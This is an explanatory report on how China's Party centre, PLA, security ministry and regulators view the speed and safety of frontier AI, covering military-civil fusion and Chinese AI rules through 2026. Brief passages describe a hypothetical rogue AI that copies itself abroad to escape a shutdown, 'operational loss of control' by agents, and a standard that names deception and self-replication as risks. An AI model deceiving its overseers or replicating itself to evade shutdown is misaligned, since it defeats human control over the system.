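# The Chinese state and military on the speed and safety of frontier AI

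## Who sets the pace of AI in China, and what a slowdown would ask of them

China and the United States build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Chinese government promotes AI as an industry, wants it for its armed forces and regulates the content models may produce for the public. Different bodies handle these tasks, and the Chinese Communist Party, under General Secretary Xi Jinping, has authority over all of them.

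The views of China's security institutions on the speed of AI development became a practical matter abroad in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". Amodei said this would need China's cooperation (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Within days, China's minister of state security published a warning about AI and Beijing rejected the slowdown (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument among Americans who work on the problem. They reason that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't because China won't slow down too. The argument depends on the claim that China won't, which Thompson kept hearing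 from people who began by saying they were no experts on China. Would China's security institutions help a slowdown, refuse it, or exploit it to catch up?

What a slowdown would require of Chinese officials depends on the kind of slowdown. In a unilateral pause, one side stops while its rivals continue, so an American one would require nothing of them. Chinese developers would carry on, and the American lead (the months China would need, at its usual pace, to reach the present American level) would shrink.

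In a coordinated slowdown, the leading countries or companies would limit the pace of AI together. Authorities in Beijing would have to order companies to train weaker models than they could, and each government would want some way to check on the other. If both sides stopped at a fixed level of capability, China could catch up, whereas a limit on the rate of improvement would keep it behind for as long as the deal lasted. According to *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), Chinese leaders worry about falling further behind at least as much as they worry about safety, so they have good reason to care which kind of limit is proposed.

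Guardrails narrower than a pause do not slow AI development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Xi and Donald Trump agreed at their September 2026 summit to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither side agreed to slow anything. The two governments had held their first AI talks of this round within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Guardrails also offer Beijing an equal seat in setting standards, which a pause does not. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, takes that seat to be Beijing's real demand. China's agreement to guardrails is therefore weak evidence that it wants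 to slow down.

### The bodies that decide

The best public guide to China's AI bureaucracy is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote after an earlier Trump-Xi summit in May 2026. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars within the bureaucracy. It is fairly clear what each body controls, but any account of what each would gain or lose from faster AI development is partly inference.

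The Party centre holds the real power over AI in China, though ministries draft almost all of the regulations and the State Council, the cabinet, has issued the big development plans. The Party's top leaders chair commissions that direct the ministries. From faster AI the centre gains growth, military strength and less dependence on American technology. It also has the most to lose if AI loosens the Party's hold on politics, which *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) identifies as the centre's chief worry. Nobody lower down has the authority to trade those gains against that risk.

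The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission has an equipment department and a science and technology committee, both of which the Asia Society traces to Xi's 2015 reforms. RAND (2026) describes AI as one of Xi's top priorities and as central to what the PLA calls intelligentization, the use of AI in sensing, decision and attack. Faster AI development could give the PLA better weapons and faster staff work, and also raises the risk of fielding systems that commanders can't rely on. Lee finds little in published doctrine to suggest that any group in the PLA favours restraint. But the PLA doesn't regulate civilian developers, and Sheehan doesn't list it among the makers of AI policy, so its enthusiasm for AI influences companies mainly through the Party centre and through what it buys.

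The **Ministry of State Security (MSS)** is China's civilian intelligence and secret police service. It reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), and takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Better models would help both its officers and its adversaries. The minister named two American models as dangers to Chinese infrastructure, and that fear is as much a reason to want Chinese developers to speed up as to want American ones to slow down.

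**The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, and it makes companies register and test models before release. It is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so few layers separate it from the top leadership. Each new kind of AI product gives it more to regulate and more problems it could miss.

**The planning and industry ministries.** The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership also gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries, though Beijing never announced this. It runs AI Plus, the State Council's 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy, government and research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses and much of the technical testing. Both ministries gain from speed,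 mainly in adoption. AI Plus aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. A limit on training the next frontier model would hurt these ministries less than a limit on deploying current models, but it would leave idle some of the computing capacity that the NDRC builds.

**The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).** MOST led the national AI plan of 2017. Since a 2023 reorganisation, it has served as the office of a Party science commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. It advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds large projects, so it has an interest in fast progress, but it now has little direct role in regulation.

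### Control against speed

Lee, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, sorts these bodies into two camps. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, meaning how fast capabilities should grow relative to anyone's ability to test and secure them. In China, according to Lee, the debate is about control against speed, where "control" means the Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee puts the MSS and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed. Lee describes a smaller community, with far less authority, that worries about loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts outside human oversight and cannot be brought back under it. Lee's main evidence is the security minister's essay, which puts political security first among its risks and calls for stronger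 Party leadership and domestic technology, but not for a slowdown.

Lee's account of what Chinese officials worry about is persuasive. The division into two camps is less convincing, as Lee partly concedes. MIIT co-signed the rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's main AI risk framework, which covers loss of control. Sheehan's map makes the division even less clear. The NDRC, supposedly a champion of speed, has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, and Sheehan's contacts say China's AI safety association is under it.

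The controllers do not want less AI either. The same security minister, in Cowhig's (2026) translation, treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. Better models can also do the controllers' own work. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* argues that regulation has made the Chinese model DeepSeek well suited to steering public opinion. The foundation's journal, China Brief (2025), concludes that Beijing treats controlling general AI and spreading it through the economy as "mutually reinforcing, not competing".

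The past decade fits fixed camps badly as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a period after 2017 when MOST led and the CAC was marginal; its label for the years to early 2020 is the Carnegie Endowment's "Go-Go Era", with heavy investment and minimal regulation. A crackdown on technology companies followed. Then ChatGPT exposed the gap with the United States, and the leadership, in Sheehan's telling, reconsidered how much to control and how much to encourage. What seems to have moved the balance each time was the centre's reading of China's position, more than one ministry beating another. (Seems, because a ministry that lost quietly would leave little trace.)

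Beijing's confidence that it can control AI may even remove a reason to slow down. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a hypothetical response to a rogue AI in which Beijing switches it off, shuts down the internet and detains those responsible. An official who trusts those powers will find warnings about loss of control less urgent, but they might not work against a system that had already copied itself abroad.

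### One word for safety and security

Agencies are hard to place partly because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), a Wuhan University computer scientist, argues for two separate terms in *此安全非彼安全*, using a test from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby: safety is about the system harming its environment, and security is about the environment harming the system. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers could see a change of mission, but both words are ordinarily translated into Chinese as *anquan*. The two dangers can also overlap, as when a hacker disables a train's brakes.

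In Chinese politics, "safety" also covers the security of the regime, so an official sentence about "AI safety" may refer to a model that fails or escapes control, defence against hackers and spies, or speech that threatens Party rule. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a draft Chinese standard translated by Georgetown University's CSET, is an example. The standard's full title includes both "cybersecurity" and "safety", and its main purpose is to stop models producing content the Party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. Alex Colville of the China Media Project cites the CAC's standards as a reason not to assume that Chinese companies mean the same thing as Western ones when they sign safety pledges.

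Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure which sense of *anquan* prevails. They took official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 and scored how much more often two words occur close together than chance would predict, on a scale where 1 means they always do. The word most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability", at 0.242. In American texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" was "robustness", at 0.383. Guo and Zhang had predicted something like this, and they infer that China governs AI through a "holistic state logic" in which political order comes first. The scores support that conclusion only weakly, because "testing" (0.226) and "rights" (0.225) come close behind "stability", and "society", which they also expected to find, is missing from the top five. The most influential terms in their Chinese network concern generated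 content and its labelling, so the sample probably leans towards the issues the CAC regulates.

Context is usually a better guide than counting to whether *anquan* means safety or security. The Third Plenum resolution, the Central Committee's July 2024 reform document, places its line on AI *anquan* near food, drugs and biosafety, so Sheehan reads it as public safety. The text around an older slogan, that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", pointed instead to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Xi's call in Washington for "human control" of AI could still be read either way, and Lee asks whose control Xi means.

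### How much weight a text can bear

A minister's statement and a clause in a regulation are very different evidence, even when the meaning is clear. The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest, based on how firmly a text commits the state and how serious the consequences of ignoring it would be.

| Kind of evidence | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | What developers must do, and which agencies signed | Whether officials enforce it |
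| Central Committee document | Priorities that every ministry must act on | Timing, the agency in charge, often the meaning of key terms |
| Leader's speech | Direction, and the phrases officials will repeat | What the leader would give up to get there |
| Procurement notice | What one unit wanted and meant to pay for | Whether anyone delivered it, and whether it worked |
| Signed ministerial essay | The line a ministry will defend in public | Whether other ministries agree |
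| Party journal article | What an authoritative outlet is willing to print | Whether the leadership has adopted the view |
| Think-tank or academic paper | Ideas in circulation among advisers | Whether anyone with power accepts them |

The order of these sources depends on the question. A procurement notice is better evidence of what the PLA is doing than any speech. Even the sources in the top row don't settle everything. In its note on the final version of the generative AI standard, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

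Speeches are worth comparing closely because Party drafters reuse formulas, so a new phrase stands out. After Xi addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing group Concordia AI, pointed out that the official summary mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which was more specific than the Third Plenum resolution. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the same speech called it "only one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking. Both comments are fair, because new wording can precede new rules but does not come with a budget or inspectors. The same caution applies to the article on an "intelligence explosion" that the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ran in November 2026. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs (2026) observes in *Trump on superintelligence*.

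Documents with little authority sometimes turn out to be early signs of official policy. In 2021 an expert committee under MOST issued nonbinding ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Two years later nearly the same words appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. One reason to expect this occasionally is that, according to Sheehan, Chinese academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and have more say in policy than their American counterparts. Such cases are easy to overrate, though, because the proposals that went nowhere are much harder to find.

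## Military-civil fusion and the turn to intelligentized warfare, 2015 to 2022

From 2015 to 2019 Chinese leaders talked constantly about military-civil fusion, then almost stopped using the term. Fusion is the strategy of joining civilian and defence research, industry and talent so that each serves the other. If it works as its planners intended, the PLA gains when a Chinese AI company advances and loses when that company slows down. How hard the PLA would resist a slowdown therefore depends partly on how well fusion works.

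### From an old ambition to a national strategy

The ambition behind military-civil fusion predates Xi. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces it to the early 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping wanted economic growth and military modernization to support each other. Little came of this, and through the 1990s and 2000s the PLA kept buying mainly from state-owned defence conglomerates, sometimes even when private firms may have had better products. CNAS suspects that graft and familiarity were part of the reason.

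Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. On 12 March, during the annual parliamentary sessions, he called on the country to "deeply implement" it, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat. The 2015 defence white paper and the Five-Year Plan of March 2016 each had a subsection on fusion. The plan gave priority to the sea, space and cyberspace, but not yet to AI. In 2017 the Party created a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and the provinces set up their own commissions. CNAS interprets the new commissions as a sign of frustration, because leaders who were happy with the ministries' progress would not have needed them.

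The State Council brought AI into the strategy that summer with its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, completed on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists three targets for China: to keep pace with the world's advanced level in AI by 2020, to make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Integrating AI with the economy, society and national defence is a main theme of the plan. It includes defence, along with medicine and agriculture, among the fields that should use AI widely by 2025, and it calls for military and civilian institutes to share research results with each other. Its goal of an "all-element, multi-domain, highly efficient" pattern of military-civil integration closely matches the wording of the 2015 defence white paper.

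Military vocabulary had thus entered a civilian plan. But under another of the plan's basic principles, "Market-Dominant", companies choose the technical route and lead on product standards, while the government plans, supports, regulates and guards security. The plan lists the two principles next to each other without ranking them.

At the Party Congress in October 2017, Xi paired fusion with a second, vaguer phrase. The official English version, which appears in the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration*, is "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Scholars usually translate it as "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". A 2024 article in War on the Rocks treats the speech as a turning point because in it Xi tied fusion to China's ambition to lead the world in national power. The same Congress wrote fusion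 into the Party's charter.

### How a military need reaches a civilian laboratory

If a PLA intelligence unit wants software that reads foreign documents faster than its analysts can, the engineers who could build it probably work for companies that have never sold to the military. Since 2015 the authorities have opened public procurement platforms where such companies can find tenders and bid. The PLA has also copied the open competitions of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Central Military Commission's equipment department directed one in machine reading for military intelligence, with the search company Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as co-organisers. The commission's science and technology body also set up a "rapid-response" team, first in Shenzhen, to find commercial technology with military uses. CNAS compares it to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit,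 which looks for such technology in Silicon Valley.

To research or produce advanced weapons, a company needs a certificate that only about 1,000 private enterprises held in 2016. Not every supplier needs one, so the number of participants was higher. A company must also meet secrecy rules, and it cannot get the necessary licences if it has foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau. That is a high barrier for China's leading technology companies, many of which raised money abroad. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left an American stock exchange and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

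Funding is meant to make military-civil fusion worth the trouble. CNAS counted more than 35 investment funds for fusion founded since 2015, with an anticipated total of $68.5 billion. That total is uncertain, because there is some evidence that funds leave part of their money unspent or announce more than they have raised. Some may also pass money back to the state-owned defence groups whose dominance the strategy was supposed to reduce.

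Joint laboratories bring civilian and military organisations closer together than purchases do. Baidu's laboratory with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group reportedly worked on AI for command and control. In Qingdao, a civilian marine science laboratory and the navy's Submarine Academy founded a joint laboratory in 2016 under a rear admiral. Its members have since fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines, according to *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. Local governments arrange much of this cooperation. Tianjin officials wrote an action plan for fusion in "intelligent technology" to meet requirements including those of the national AI plan, according to CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*. Shared technical standards would help because a part built to a common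 specification can go into a military system without a redesign. However, CNAS found that local initiatives remained inconsistent despite efforts to standardise them.

Several hundred universities take military funding, educate military students or do defence research. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with long ties to the arms industry that includes Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Singh (2026), in *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India*, cites a CSET study of where graduates went to work. Six of the Seven Sons accounted for 16 percent of the employed graduates in the data, but about 72 percent of those who joined the big defence companies. The defence industry therefore had a reliable supply of engineers, but mostly from the universities that had always provided them, even though fusion was supposed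 to widen the range of sources.

### What compels a company, and what rewards it

In October 2019 Mike Pence, then the American vice president, said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military" by law and presidential fiat. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, repeated the claim three months later and added "under penalty of law".

CNAS found no law that compels everyone to take part in military-civil fusion. The Party charter lists fusion among several strategies, but it binds only Party members. The National Defense Law of 1997 provides for rewards for contributions to defence and penalties for refusing "national defense obligations", and the National Security Law of 2015 gives every enterprise a duty to protect national security. Officials could interpret either law broadly, but neither sets up a procedure for transferring technology. China's legislature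 put a law on fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by autumn 2018, but had made little progress with it by 2020. Chinese experts meanwhile complained that fusion lacked legal standing, which suggests that existing law did not compel everyone to take part.

Refusing the state can still be risky for a company. CNAS accepts that the party-state can take a particular technology without any statute if it wants it badly enough. Sustained cooperation is harder to force, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers. Companies also delay or resist requests. When the CAC asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi handed it over as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Officials have therefore relied more on financing, contracts and the prestige of a place on the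 "national team" for AI. The same resistance would be a problem for the Chinese government if it wanted its AI companies to slow down.

Some companies end up serving the military without anyone compelling or rewarding them. Unitree, which makes walking robots, said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made the military versions of its machines. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks accepts that this is largely true and argues that the Party brought the military to Unitree without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent. This may be the most important route for AI, because the PLA, like any other user, can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify), including an American one.

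### Why AI was to decide the tempo of war

PLA theorists divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization gave armies engines, armour and aircraft. Informatization, the main effort from the 2000s, linked sensors, headquarters and weapons through digital networks. The third stage, intelligentization (*zhinenghua*), adds AI to those networks. Singh describes a vision in which AI decision aids and autonomous platforms work together on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The stages overlap, so a unit can still be short of trucks and radios while military academies study drone swarms.

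The idea reached the top level of public doctrine on 24 July 2019, when the State Council Information Office released a defence white paper, *China’s National Defense in the New Era*. According to the translation in Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*, war was evolving faster towards its informatized form, and intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". The previous white paper, four years earlier, had used "intelligent" only to describe new weapons, along with "stealthy" and "unmanned", and not to describe a form of war. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, also took the phrase "on the horizon" as a hint that the PLA expected a new kind of war. The phrase gave no date, however, and by the white paper's own account even the second stage, informatization, was unfinished.

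The expectation that AI would set the pace of war follows from the effects of informatization. A commander has to gather information, interpret it, decide and act. Networks had made gathering information and acting very fast, but they delivered more data than a staff could read, so human judgement became the slow part. If AI shortens that part, the faster side acts on current information while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation. The advantage grows with the number of machines involved, because nobody can steer hundreds of drones one by one.

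Some PLA writers extended this reasoning to a "singularity" in combat, the point at which fighting moves too fast for human minds to follow and commanders have to leave many decisions to machines. The title of Kania (2017), *Battlefield Singularity*, comes from this idea. Other Chinese thinking kept a role for people. The State Council's 2017 plan lists "human-machine blended intelligence" as a research priority and, in the same sentence, "autonomous cooperation and decision-making", so the government was backing both approaches.

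In the singularity argument, commanders give up control deliberately, because a side that keeps a person in every decision will be slower than a side that doesn't. This differs from the usual worry that control will be lost by accident. Unilateral restraint then looks like a way to lose, though an agreement that bound both sides would remove much of the pressure to give up control. The theory was largely untested, because the PLA had not fought a major war since 1979. PLA writers later published doubts about how far they could trust such systems.

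Most of this doctrine took shape before ChatGPT. Recognising targets, combining sensor data and controlling swarms are specialised tasks, and many do not need the most capable general-purpose models. The white paper is good evidence that the PLA wanted AI, but much weaker evidence that it needed frontier models to improve quickly.

### A pipeline or an aspiration

American officials in the first Trump administration described fusion as a pipeline. They reasoned that if Beijing had removed the barriers between civilian and military research, anything a Chinese laboratory learned, including from a foreign partner, would reach the PLA. Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Google's work in China could bring "direct benefit" to the Chinese military. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese students and researchers with links to institutions involved in fusion. Later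 writers have made the case more carefully. *Role of Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) describes a whole-of-society approach meant to turn the PLA into a force that can challenge the United States in the Indo-Pacific. In an article summarised in CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), two CSET analysts argue that China is rapidly integrating civilian technology into its forces. CSET's work on the subject draws on 2,857 award notices for AI-related defence contracts.

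CNAS argues that fusion was "primarily aspirational". State-owned defence groups kept their monopolies, and Xi largely gave up trying to reform them. Private companies could usually earn more from civilian customers, without the licences and secrecy rules of defence work. In 2019 Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech enterprises did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. Chinese analysts considered fusion most advanced in the United States. According to more recent writing in War on the Rocks, entrenched problems in the party-state, where political patronage counts for more than professional merit, still limit both fusion and procurement reform.

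Pence and Pompeo were describing what the state could take, while CNAS was describing what it had obtained, so they disagree less than it appears. CNAS has the stronger argument on whether the law compels sharing. But the 2 percent figure, often quoted against the pipeline reading, reveals little about frontier AI. It is a share of all private high-tech firms, most of which don't make frontier AI, and only a handful of companies train China's best models. If two or three of those companies worked closely with the PLA, the national percentage would barely change. The figure is also from 2019, and fusion was supposed to grow.

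Elsa Kania, one of the sceptics and a co-author of the CNAS study, put more weight on the danger when she testified to a congressional commission in April 2023. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States, and thought it might be especially effective in AI and other fields where the American advantage was not secure. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a policy can disappoint across an economy and still work in the few areas where the military most wants civilian technology.

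### The term goes, the offices stay

The term "military-civil fusion" disappeared quickly. In *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*, Ho noted at the time that Premier Li Keqiang left it out of the government's annual work report in 2020, after it had appeared every year since 2014. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019. That year's white paper mentions it once in passing, and the official English version renders it as "aligning civil and military endeavors". The Party's recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan referred to "unity between the PLA and the people", an echo of Mao. Defense One (2021) observed that the strategy's long-term goal remained, as did its call for coordinated development in critical new fields. The Five-Year Plans of March 2021 and March 2026 do not use the term.

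Foreign pressure is the most likely reason. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019, after foreign criticism grew. The label became a greater liability for Chinese companies in 2020, when the Trump administration cited fusion in its visa ban and then in an order limiting investment.

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that provincial fusion commissions were still at work in 2025 and that the strategy remained in the Party charter after the 2022 revision. An appendix to Guangdong's plan for 2021 to 2025 mentions a separate, unpublished provincial plan for "deep development" of fusion. The Qingdao submarine laboratory dropped the word "fusion" from its name and kept operating. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that at least 18 listed companies had disguised the name of an investor,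 the national fusion fund, in shareholder reports. Some deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" and others replaced them with asterisks.

A phrase from 2017, the "integrated national strategic system", replaced "military-civil fusion". Cheung reports that Xi referred to the system again at the Party Congress of October 2022 and called national security "the bedrock of national rejuvenation". Xi also wanted technological advances turned into fighting power faster. Five major Chinese media and defence outlets together used the phrase fewer than 20 times a year on average between 2017 and 2021, but 127 times in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had discussed it with military delegates that March. Cheung considers the new programme bigger and bolder than fusion because it covers reserves, infrastructure and preparation for war as well as technology. That may be right, but Beijing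 had issued no major policy document on it, as Cheung notes, so its scale has to be inferred from speeches and essays by military scholars. There is firmer evidence of its link to fusion, since a specialist at the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2023 that the central fusion commission was responsible for the new system's overall design. By late 2025 official writers had added another term, "new quality combat forces", which the Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* links to the same national system.

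*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* concludes from this episode that China's most authoritative policy texts have little value on defence, because a reader can't know what the drafters removed. Its second example is a 2013 speech by Xi on maritime power. Xinhua's summary didn't mention the navy, but the full text, which Xiamen University put online by mistake, called for faster naval modernization. The public also knows Xi's 2025 remarks to the Politburo on AI through an official summary, so the absence of military aims from such a text shows very little. The article goes too far, though, if it means that what the drafters leave in is also worthless, because Guangdong's appendix and the Party charter, both official texts, are part of the proof that fusion survived.

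### A stake in speed, but not the controls

According to Singh, the PLA hopes fusion in AI will shorten development times, lower costs and give it more suppliers to choose from. All three depend on civilian companies continuing to improve at their own expense. A limit on training new models would eventually deprive the PLA of technology it had expected to get cheaply, so it has a reason to want Chinese AI to advance quickly. It would not feel the loss immediately, because it would still have years of work adapting existing models. A pause also would not change the licences and secrecy rules that slow it down.

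The PLA has a stake in the laboratories' progress but does not direct it. It can publish tenders, sponsor contests, share laboratories and use whatever is openly available, and state funds can invest. None of this lets a general decide which model a frontier company trains next, or when. The 2017 plan left the technical route to companies, and a Party commission heads the fusion system, so the PLA would have to persuade Xi if it objected to a slowdown.

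## What Chinese rules require of an AI model, 2021 to 2026

The State Council's 2017 plan let companies choose their technical route, and the binding rules Chinese regulators have written since then mostly do the same. A company needs approval before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, but not to train a bigger model than its last one. This difference stems from the original job of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which was to police what people see online.

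### From news feeds to agents

China's first binding rules on algorithms covered recommendation algorithms, which pick a user's next video or news item. The CAC and three other agencies issued the rules in December 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. Companies had to let users turn off personalised recommendations. A company whose service had "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also had to file a description of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. Later rules use the same phrase to define who must file, and it is broad enough to cover most services that communicate with the public.

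Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic images, voices and text, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They required providers to verify users' identities and label material that might mislead people. The rules were designed with face-swapping and cloned voices in mind, and a chatbot that would discuss any subject was harder to regulate.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are still the core of China's rules for AI models. The CAC published a draft in April 2023 and the final text in July. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", work to prevent discrimination, protect personal information and train on data from lawful sources. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

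The CAC followed with narrower rules. In September 2024 it drafted a requirement that AI-generated content carry both visible and hidden labels. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the draft also required online platforms to add warnings to synthetic material. The final version took effect in September 2025. In December 2025, according to the legal publisher Chambers, the CAC released draft rules on AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality, and the final rules were in place by October 2026.

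All of these are departmental rules, which rank below statutes. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute. In October 2025, while the amendment was still a draft, Rimjhim Singh reported in Business Standard that lawmakers saw it as a "guiding principle". The legislature adopted it later that month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it places no specific duty on developers.

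In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes the guidelines as China's first systematic attempt to govern agents specifically. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the central idea is to sort decisions into those only the user may take, those the user must authorise and those the agent may take alone. Developers must also improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

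The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) points out. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official mentions it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, so the term seems closer to a phone assistant exceeding its permissions than to a system permanently escaping human oversight. The first technical task in the guidelines is to "continuously improve the performance of general-purpose foundation models", as translated by the newsletter Sinocism. The guidelines are formally "implementation opinions", a type of document that directs policy and normally carries no penalties of its own.

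MIIT's notice of 6 November 2026 is closer to a hard requirement, but it covers only phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with built-in agents. It calls for risk assessments and more detailed testing before these devices may connect to the network, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Before upgrading an agent on devices already in use, a company must draw up a plan and have experts evaluate it.

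### What the CAC gave up in 2023

The CAC's April 2023 draft was much stricter than the final measures it issued with six other agencies three months later. The agencies dropped several of the most demanding clauses, though Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes the final measures as building on the draft.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
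| Training data | Guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Banned output | Retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, correct the model and report, with no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | No fines of its own; warnings, correction orders, suspension |
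| Research | No exemption | Exempt if nobody offers the result to the public |

One reason for the change is that a language model produces likely text, so no developer could have guaranteed that its output was true, and the draft would have put every chatbot in China in breach of the law. Another may be the influence of ministries that gain from a growing industry. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but three such bodies, the NDRC, MIIT and MOST, co-signed the final version. The leadership's rethink after ChatGPT also favored looser rules.

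The CAC's concessions mostly eased the engineering requirements, and the political duties remained. The final text still bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, and it lists these bans before any technical requirement.

### One chatbot's route to approval

A Chinese start-up that trains its own model and wants to offer it as a free chatbot must make a full filing (*bei'an*), which goes up to the national CAC, because the service can influence public opinion. If the start-up instead connects its app to another company's approved model, it only has to register with the local cyberspace office.

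"Filing" is a mild word for this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, says that the process resembles a licensing regime. The start-up begins by assessing itself, or pays an outside body to do it, against a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. (It is the final version of the draft standard that CSET translated, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.)

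The document lists 31 risks in five groups, from inciting subversion to discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. Its thresholds are precise:

- If more than 5 percent of the material from a data source is illegal or harmful, the company may not train on that source.
- The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Staff put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
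- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions that it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot silent on politics.

The document also mentions long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. A model that was very good at hacking could therefore still pass, as long as its answers on subjects such as Taiwan were acceptable.

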